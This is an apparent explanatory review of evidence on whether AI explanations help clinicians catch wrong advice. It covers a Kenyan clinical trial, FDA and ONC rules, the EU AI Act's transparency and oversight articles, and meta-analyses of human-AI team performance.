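The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

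Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when officers had the AI tool. The doctors based their ratings on the notes, and officers could copy the AI's text into them, so better notes may not always mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a study at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after a language model commented. The researchers compared both versions with the judgement of physicians who examined the same patients, and with laboratory tests for common conditions.

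In Kenya, under-reliance seems to have been the larger problem. The reviewers judged the advice in 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers judged the officers' response to the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

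This is very different from the experiments in which doctors accepted wrong advice. The Kenyan officers were treating real patients in visits that typically lasted 11 minutes, and a red alert prompted them to change a plan they had already written. Some advice may also have been impractical for the patient or the clinic. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's output were similarly reluctant to change their answers.

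The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics, and OpenAI gave that company computing credits and technical advice. The trial also did not test the tool's written reasons for its advice separately from its alerts.

### What may still apply to newer models

All of these studies used models that newer ones have surpassed. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The accuracy of these models and the size of their lead over doctors are poor guides to current systems. Newer models may also give the same answer with or without step-by-step instructions, which would remove one source of the benefit that Spitzer and colleagues measured.

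The findings about people are more likely to last. Doctors may continue to favour the first item on a list, accept explanations without checking them closely, and resist changing a plan they have already made. Mistakes might become harder to notice as models improve, because the remaining errors may be subtler and the explanations more convincing.

If an AI were more accurate, explanations would be valuable mainly for persuading people to trust it. If it were right 95 percent of the time and people reacted as the students in Wuhan did, explanations would raise their average accuracy by 5.7 points (0.95 × 6.3 − 0.05 × 4.9). People with explanations would score about 89.5 percent, still less than the AI alone, mostly because they would not always accept its right answers. They would still correct fewer than one in ten of its errors.

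## What US and EU rules require of explanations and human oversight

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews decision support software. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from FDA oversight, provided that clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding.

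### The four conditions for the US exemption

To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

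Software that analyzes chest X-rays, skin photographs, mammograms or colonoscopy video fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how good its explanations are. Sepsis alerts also remain devices, because the FDA considers them specific diagnostic outputs for urgent decisions.

Manufacturers can still sell software that fails the test, including opaque models, but they have to meet the requirements for medical devices, which often include FDA review before sale. The fourth condition therefore requires them to explain the software's advice only if they want to avoid device regulation.

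To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show relevant patient details and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might need to describe. It does not ask for evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model or that clinicians use it to catch errors, although it notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

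### A tool that passes and a tool that fails

The FDA gives examples of software that meets the criteria and software that does not. In the two examples below, the user has enough time and training to review the advice, and the software does not analyse images. The mammogram tool uses the radiologist's written report.

| | Treatment options for kidney failure | Follow-up options after a mammogram |
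|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | Published practice guidelines | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites |
| Inputs | Identified, with a note if any are missing | Not adequately disclosed |
| Development and testing | Described, with the guidelines named | Summary results only, without details such as the mix of patients |
| Reasons for this patient's advice | How the patient's details match the guideline's criteria | No information on which variables mattered most |
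| FDA's conclusion | Not a device | Device |

A doctor can check the kidney tool's advice against the guideline. The developer of the mammogram tool could correct its first two faults by disclosing more, and a SHAP chart might correct the third by showing which variables had the most influence. But the doctor would still have no published standard to check the recommendation against, and the experiments with feature scores give little reason to expect that the chart would reveal a wrong recommendation.

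### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. In 2022 it had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has changed only its enforcement, not its interpretation of the law, and has not defined "clinically appropriate".

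Showing clinicians a list of options may not protect patients better than showing a single answer, even though a list seems to leave more to the clinician's judgement. The US radiologists who worked with GPT-4 overrode far fewer of its wrong answers when they saw five diagnoses than when they saw only one.

The FDA also now accepts some risk scores, such as software that estimates the risk of future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is still regulated as a device.

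The FDA used to count urgency against software under the third condition. It now does so under the fourth, reasoning that hurried clinicians cannot review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. Covington expects the change to make little practical difference. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004.

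Newer experiments give much better evidence that automation bias is a real danger, but also suggest that it does not depend on urgency. The radiologists who rated mammograms with a fictitious AI were not handling emergencies, yet even the most experienced were usually wrong when the AI was wrong. These results cast doubt on the FDA's examples, which treat adequate time, training and information as sufficient for independent review.

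Rules for software that generates text are still developing. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper outlines a way to assess risk based on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

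### Evidence about the human-AI team

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. Under the seventh, developers should consider how well people and the AI perform together, not only how well the model performs alone, according to HealthExec's *10 principles that 3 regulators deem essential for healthcare AI development*. Under others, developers should test devices in clinically relevant conditions and give users clear information. In *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), the same three regulators built on the principles about human-AI teams and information for users.

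The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, adopted its own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, describe it as practically identical to the original. In April 2026, the forum released a draft framework that covers the whole life of an AI device, including human oversight, according to RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*.

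The original document is two pages long and does not explain how to test a human-AI team. To show that an explanation makes a team safer, a manufacturer would need to compare clinicians working alone, with the AI's advice, and with the advice plus its explanation. The clinicians should be similar to those who will use the product, and the manufacturer should report the clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

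The number of wrong recommendations in the test matters most. Suppose clinicians who see only the AI's advice decide correctly in 30 percent of the cases where the advice is wrong, and the manufacturer hopes that adding an explanation will raise this to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, the manufacturer would need about 360 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, getting that many from an ordinary mix of cases would take about 3,600 decisions per group.

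The manufacturer could instead select cases that the AI gets wrong. If each clinician saw 12 of them, 30 clinicians per group would provide 360 decisions, though the test would need somewhat more clinicians because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. However, clinicians who see many errors may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be in a hospital, so the manufacturer would also need to monitor the product in use.

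*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) reports on an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. Eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients were at high risk of a heart attack, then saw a neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation that ranked the features. The network was wrong about two of the patients.

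In six of the ten cases, most clinicians at first disagreed with the network, and they switched to its answer in five of those. This improved their accuracy overall, but in one case they went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The regulators took this as a sign of automation bias or badly calibrated trust. With so few cases and no group that saw predictions without explanations, the study cannot show what the explanations contributed.

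In workshops before the pilot, the expert group had examined another of the network's mistakes. The network had classified a low-risk patient as high risk with 97 percent confidence, and its explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke. These were all medically sensible reasons, so nothing in the list would have suggested an error to a clinician.

### The US rule on source attributes

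The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. More than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The ONC (2024) revised its criteria for decision support in a rule called HTI-1. Under this rule, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software must give users a set of facts about the tool, called source attributes.

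*ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, counts 31 of these attributes, which cover matters such as the training data, the tool's funding, and its performance across patient groups. This information is often called a model card or compared to a nutrition label. It describes the tool as a whole and does not explain the advice for any one patient. The health department wanted it to help clinical users judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

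The ONC has now decided to drop the model card requirement. It proposed the change in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes only 14 and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the ONC removed the model card requirement completely, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

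The government scheduled the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), for publication on 28 October. The rule takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. The old requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December.

The ONC's doubts about the clinical utility of model cards are reasonable if utility means that doctors use them at the bedside. Clinicians who worked with the TREWS sepsis alert had little time even for the stars that marked important measurements. But a hospital choosing a product has more time and different questions, such as whether anyone outside Epic had tested the company's first sepsis model. Hospitals can still demand such information in their contracts, but federal rules will no longer set a minimum.

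### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and limits, and the arrangements for human oversight. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

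The Act requires that users can interpret an output, which is different from knowing how the model produced it, though people often summarise the rule as a requirement for explainable AI. A doctor can interpret the ventilator model's output of 0.93 by knowing that it is the estimated probability that the patient is not ready to have the breathing tube removed, how accurate such estimates are, and which patients the developers tested them on. None of this shows why the model gave that patient 0.93. The Act does not require a feature attribution or a heat map, and a developer could comply with a model whose calculations nobody can follow. How much transparency is enough will depend on the system and on technical standards that are still incomplete.

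Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Under Article 26, hospitals must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

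Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors considerably lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who had been trained to evaluate AI output. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so regulators could ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, but the article does not specify a test or a success rate.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly and adversely affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to stand-alone uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose radiologist followed an AI's reading of a mammogram would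 usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

The EU has postponed these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
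| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements for medical devices could also shrink before they apply. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission may limit them where device law already contains similar rules on AI. Until 2028, manufacturers still have to comply with the EU's existing medical device law.

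### Rules that depend on clinicians catching errors

The fourth condition of the US exemption is that clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation. If software meets this and the other conditions, the FDA does not review it as a device, so the clinician's check largely replaces the agency's. This relies heavily on explanations, yet heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. The exemption is safer for software like the kidney tool, whose advice a doctor can compare with a guideline, than for a model that learned its own patterns from past cases.

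Article 14 also depends on people noticing errors, but the EU separately requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and achieve suitable accuracy. Under the principle on human-AI teams, developers should look at how well the team performs rather than assume that oversight works.

Even if transparency does not improve decisions at the bedside, regulators have other reasons to require it, such as audit. The regulators in the MHRA's expert group had little interest in why a model reached a particular decision, but considered global explanations crucial for judging whether it was safe. They compared the most important features in three models and wanted clinicians to check that those features made medical sense. They also preferred a simpler model where it performed comparably. On the group's data, the neural network was the least readable model and had the lowest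 AUC, at 0.80, compared with 0.90 for logistic regression and 0.96 for a random forest.

Another reason to require explanations is that they help people challenge decisions. A patient who is refused a service needs to know what part the software played and what the decision was based on, even if the explanation would not have helped the official decide correctly. Transparency also supports accountability. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which can help investigators establish what the software did and whether someone should have intervened.

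An explanation's faithfulness to the model matters more when a patient uses it to challenge a decision or an investigator uses it to review one. A doctor may be able to check a recommendation against the patient's condition even if the explanation misrepresents the model. But the patient and the investigator need the actual reasons for the decision, and a fluent account that a language model writes afterwards may leave them out.

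These rules do not settle who is liable when a clinician follows wrong advice. Alattal and colleagues describe over-reliance as a legal concern but do not examine how responsibility would be divided among the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer.

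## What reviews of many studies find

Most experiments on explanations are small, and their results often conflict. A regulator or hospital would therefore normally turn to a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study on a question and assess how reliable each one is. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for their review of medical imaging and included 51 studies in which clinicians were supposed to have evaluated an AI's explanations. Heat maps were the most common type of explanation, and one heat-map method, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 studies.

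The median study had 10 clinicians, and all 51 studies together had 861 participants. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These add up to 52, not 51, so one of the counts must be wrong. The reviewers rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk regardless of its design, so the rating partly reflects sample size.

The table shows the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome directly. Safety here means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice.

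| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations did much worse on safety than on anything else, but six studies with 86 clinicians in total are too few to establish how often explanations help. One of the two negative results is also doubtful because it comes from the Italian study of which explanations clinicians prefer, which had no comparison group without explanations.

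### How explanations earn good ratings

In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers asked clinicians or a few specialists what they thought of the explanations but did not measure whether anyone's diagnosis changed. A clinician who sees ten correct predictions with sensible heat maps could reasonably call the heat maps clear and useful, but that rating cannot show what the clinician would do if the eleventh prediction were wrong. People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. When Wysocki and colleagues tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often overestimated how much they had understood.

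Studies of decisions can also be misleading, depending on what they compare. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with an AI that gave no explanation, but also comparisons with no AI, in which the benefit of the AI's advice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. This happened with one of the better studies, in which Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons worked first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results to get a cleaner map.

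The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the heat map. The reviewers list the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent among the positive effects on decisions, but the heat map contributed only 0.8 of those 6 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Of the changes surgeons made after seeing the heat map, 31 percent were wrong. If every change either corrected an error or introduced one, a net gain of 0.8 points means the surgeons changed only about 2 percent of their answers (0.8 ÷ (0.69 − 0.31)).

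### More explanation, and worse decisions

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether adding more explanation helps. They asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at each of five stages:

1. no AI
2. the AI's classification
3. the classification with a probability for each of the three classes
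4. the same, with the tumour's estimated location
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence within that location

According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the classification alone. The clinicians also found the detailed explanations harder to understand and did not trust them more.

This is a reason not to assume that more information is better, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. The clinicians all went through the stages in the same order, so they may have been tired or bored by the time they reached the most detailed displays. The AI had classified 81 percent of images correctly in testing. If it was as accurate in this study, each clinician saw only about two wrong classifications per stage, too few to measure reliably how each display affected the response to errors.

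In a larger test of wrong advice, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists make 2,760 decisions about mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Heat maps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, either alone or combined with numerical descriptions of the finding. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this experiment but left it out of their main analysis because the explanations were made by people rather than software. The results may therefore not apply to a particular product, but the failure is more striking because hand-made explanations avoid many of the faults of automatic ones.

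### Whether examples work better than heat maps

The reviewers conclude that example-based explanations show more promise than heat maps, but caution that the studies are hard to compare. They found 11 studies of example-based methods and consider an experiment with counterfactual X-rays the strongest.

A counterfactual X-ray, redrawn so that the AI changes its answer, could be more informative than a heat map for pneumonia, which appears mainly as a cloudy texture in the lungs. A heat map marks the place, but a counterfactual shows the same lung without the cloudiness. To produce such images, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained one network to redraw pneumonia X-rays as healthy and another to do the reverse. Training pushed both networks to reduce the sum of three penalties:

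how easily a further network can tell the redrawn images from real ones + λ × difference between an original and its copy after redrawing it both ways + penalty for not changing the classifier's answer

The second penalty discourages changes unrelated to the diagnosis, and λ sets its weight. The third makes the images depend on the classifier. Without it, the images would show how pneumonia cases differ from healthy ones in the training data, which may not be what the classifier uses.

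The counterfactuals scored clearly higher than two kinds of heat map on understanding, satisfaction and trust. But Mertes and colleagues designed the method for people without medical training and tested it on them. The 118 participants make up about 14 percent of the "clinicians" in the review, which was supposed to include only studies with health professionals. The experiment is good evidence that lay people like counterfactual images and feel they understand them, but not that doctors would use them to catch a wrong diagnosis.

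Both positive safety results also come from studies of example-based methods, and Cabitza led both studies. In one, 10 clinicians saw explanations that gave evidence for and against a diagnosis. They diagnosed more accurately than with a standard single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map drawn afterwards to justify an answer, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

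Contrasting explanations have an advantage in principle because they include evidence against the AI's conclusion, which gives the clinician a reason to doubt it. A heat map or list of features supports whatever the AI has concluded. But the studies of contrasting explanations had 10 and 16 readers and were run by a group testing its own designs, so they justify running a larger trial but not yet buying such a system.

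Larger experiments are less encouraging. In the Johns Hopkins study of chest X-rays, physicians who saw typical examples were about as likely to be misled by wrong advice as those who saw boxes. Seeing similar images did not protect lay people from wrong advice about skin lesions. Example-based explanations vary widely, and an example chosen to support the AI's answer may persuade people just as a heat map does.

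The review also favours concept-based explanations, which name features that doctors already use. In a study at six hospitals, 46 clinicians mostly found such explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful. Radiologists reading prostate MRI scans rated heat maps poorly in one study and concept-based explanations well in another, but these studies had only 10 and 7 readers.

### Large trials that the review missed

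Ud Din and colleagues describe randomised controlled trials as absent from this field, but their review omits one that Jabbour and colleagues published two years before the review's search. That trial randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see or not see heat maps alongside an AI's predictions. It appears to meet the review's published inclusion criteria, since it used medical images, trained networks, computed heat maps and clinicians. The review also omits the 2024 melanoma study with 116 clinicians, which appears to meet the criteria too.

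The review most likely omits them because its search did not find them. The reviewers call the experiment with 92 radiologists the largest of its kind that their search identified, which they are unlikely to have written if they had seen a trial five times that size. Their search required terms related to surveys or questionnaires, so it could easily miss papers that use other terms. The Johns Hopkins experiment, however, would probably have been ineligible because its explanations were made by hand.

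Including the two missing studies would have made the conclusions about safety less favourable, or at least firmer, because explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from the AI's errors in either study.

Other reviews also exclude many of the most relevant experiments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and excludes those that simulated the AI, because it was meant to advise designers, who have to work with the limitations of real models and explanation methods. But researchers studying how clinicians respond to errors often simulate the AI so that they can decide when it is wrong. A review that excludes such experiments will contain many studies of whether people like explanations and few of whether explanations protect patients. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also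 excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, which would have ruled out the counterfactual X-ray study.

Two more reviews suggest that the evidence is also thin outside radiology departments. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 31 studies of clinical decision support, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but they often also made the system take more mental effort to use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI used with portable scanners, smartphone cameras and similar devices. Only two gave users explanations, and neither tested whether those explanations influenced decisions. None of the 20 measured patient outcomes.

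### A favourable result from sleep medicine

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for explanations. Eight professionals who score sleep recordings marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. An AI suggested where arousals began, either from the start of scoring or after the scorer had finished a first pass. In the transparent version, scorers could also see the AI's confidence, its cut-off for marking an arousal, and feature attributions for each suggestion.

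The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which rewards finding real events and penalises both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × events found ÷ (2 × events found + false alarms + misses)

Transparency improved performance by 30 percent when scorers used the AI to check their own work, the arrangement most like a safety check. The effect was fairly consistent across the eight scorers, and seven of them said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

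However, the 30 percent compares adjusted F1 scores. The unadjusted scores were 0.59 with the transparent AI and 0.52 with the plain one, a difference of about 13 percent. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so Kraft and colleagues divided each score by what the AI achieved alone on the same recording (0.66 for the transparent condition and 0.75 for the plain one). About half of the 30 percent therefore comes from the AI's lower score on the recording used with the transparent version. The adjustment is fair only if that recording was harder for people to the same degree. When help was available from the start, the unadjusted score was slightly lower with transparency (0.54) than without it (0.58).

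The choice of which annotations to count as correct mattered even more. The researchers measured the 30 percent gain against annotations from the clinic whose scoring had trained the AI, so it partly reflects how far scorers adopted that clinic's style. Experts disagree a great deal about arousals, and the researchers also compiled a consensus from several experts. The table shows average results against that consensus for the two recordings that scorers first marked alone and then checked with the AI.

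| | Arousals found (of 76) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 53 | 61 | 0.57 |
| Scorer with AI | 64 | 90 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 73 | 137 | 0.51 |

With the AI's help, scorers found 11 more arousals but added 29 false alarms, so their F1 score did not change. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. They added more events with the transparent version than with the plain one, which suggests that transparency made the AI's advice more persuasive. The consensus may be somewhat biased against the AI, because it drew on the same scorers' unaided work. Even so, the result seriously qualifies the reported gain.

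### Strep throat and advice that was always right

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 US clinicians who see patients remotely. Each clinician judged four patients from a description and a photograph of the throat, using the Centor score, a standard checklist based on age and symptoms. They then judged four more with a mock AI that gave a positive or negative answer and one of three kinds of supporting information.

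| Support | Strep cases recognised | Other cases recognised | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% |
| AI with its accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| AI with similar and contrasting cases | 62% | 90% | 76% |

The improvement over the Centor score is large but provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, because no group saw the AI's answer alone and the Centor checklist was a weak baseline. For patients who did have strep throat, the checklist gave a probability of only 11 to 17 percent, so anyone who took it literally would have answered "negative" every time.

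The comparison between kinds of explanation is more useful. Clinicians who saw example cases were significantly better at recognising patients without strep throat than those who saw feature contributions, and they agreed with the AI more often. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that examples can help health professionals follow good advice. Even with examples, clinicians rejected a quarter of the AI's advice, although the AI made no mistakes.

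But the mock AI was right in every case, so the group that agreed most was bound to score highest. If the AI had made mistakes, agreeing so readily might have made that group the least safe.

When the AI came with accuracy figures or feature contributions, clinicians said they trusted it less than the Centor score, even though they followed it more. They also ordered more confirmatory tests for patients who did not have strep throat. A throat swab takes time and money, but unlike a bar chart of the AI's reasons, it is an independent check on the AI.

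### The same explanation, different clinicians

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of each image with parts of training images, so its explanation is, in effect, that this fetus looks like one known to be, for example, 30 weeks old.

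The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance, and it came with a small but significant increase in confidence. Some clinicians became more accurate with explanations and others less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent.

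Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, whereas the intensive care doctors' ratings were a poor guide to what they did. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these characteristics to decide who should see explanations. The study had only 10 participants and could have missed a useful predictor. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

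The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, which was lower than the average error of clinicians using the model. Nicolson and colleagues classed a decision as under-reliance when a clinician did not rely on the model even though its estimate was closer. Once explanations were available, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

### Teams compared with the better partner

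This pattern extends well beyond ultrasound. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in a meta-analysis, which pools numerical results from many studies. The experiments covered medicine and many other fields. To put different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

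g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. A negative value means that the team did worse.

| Comparison | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
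| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

AI usually improved people's performance, but on average the team did worse than the better partner working alone. Teams typically outperformed both partners only when the human was the stronger one. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the team 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

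Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to how well the team did. The researchers therefore suggest that the field should spend less effort on both, which is reasonable for average performance. But the analysis does not separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong, so explanations that helped in one group and did harm in the other could look as if they had no effect.

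The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. Results did not differ significantly by type of participant, which gives some reason to expect similar results in medicine, but the experiments varied so much that the averages cannot predict how a particular clinical team will perform. Where the law requires a clinician to decide, using the AI alone may not be an option, so it is more practical to compare the team with the human alone. Comparing the team with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone becomes more important as AI improves, because more clinical tasks will fall into the group where human involvement lowered average performance.

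In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided a task into parts and assigned each part to the human or the AI in advance. These teams slightly outperformed the better partner alone, but the interval ran from a moderate loss to a large gain (g = 0.22, −0.42 to 0.87). The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about arrangements like the one in the Swedish mammography trial, where the AI's output determined how many radiologists would read each image.
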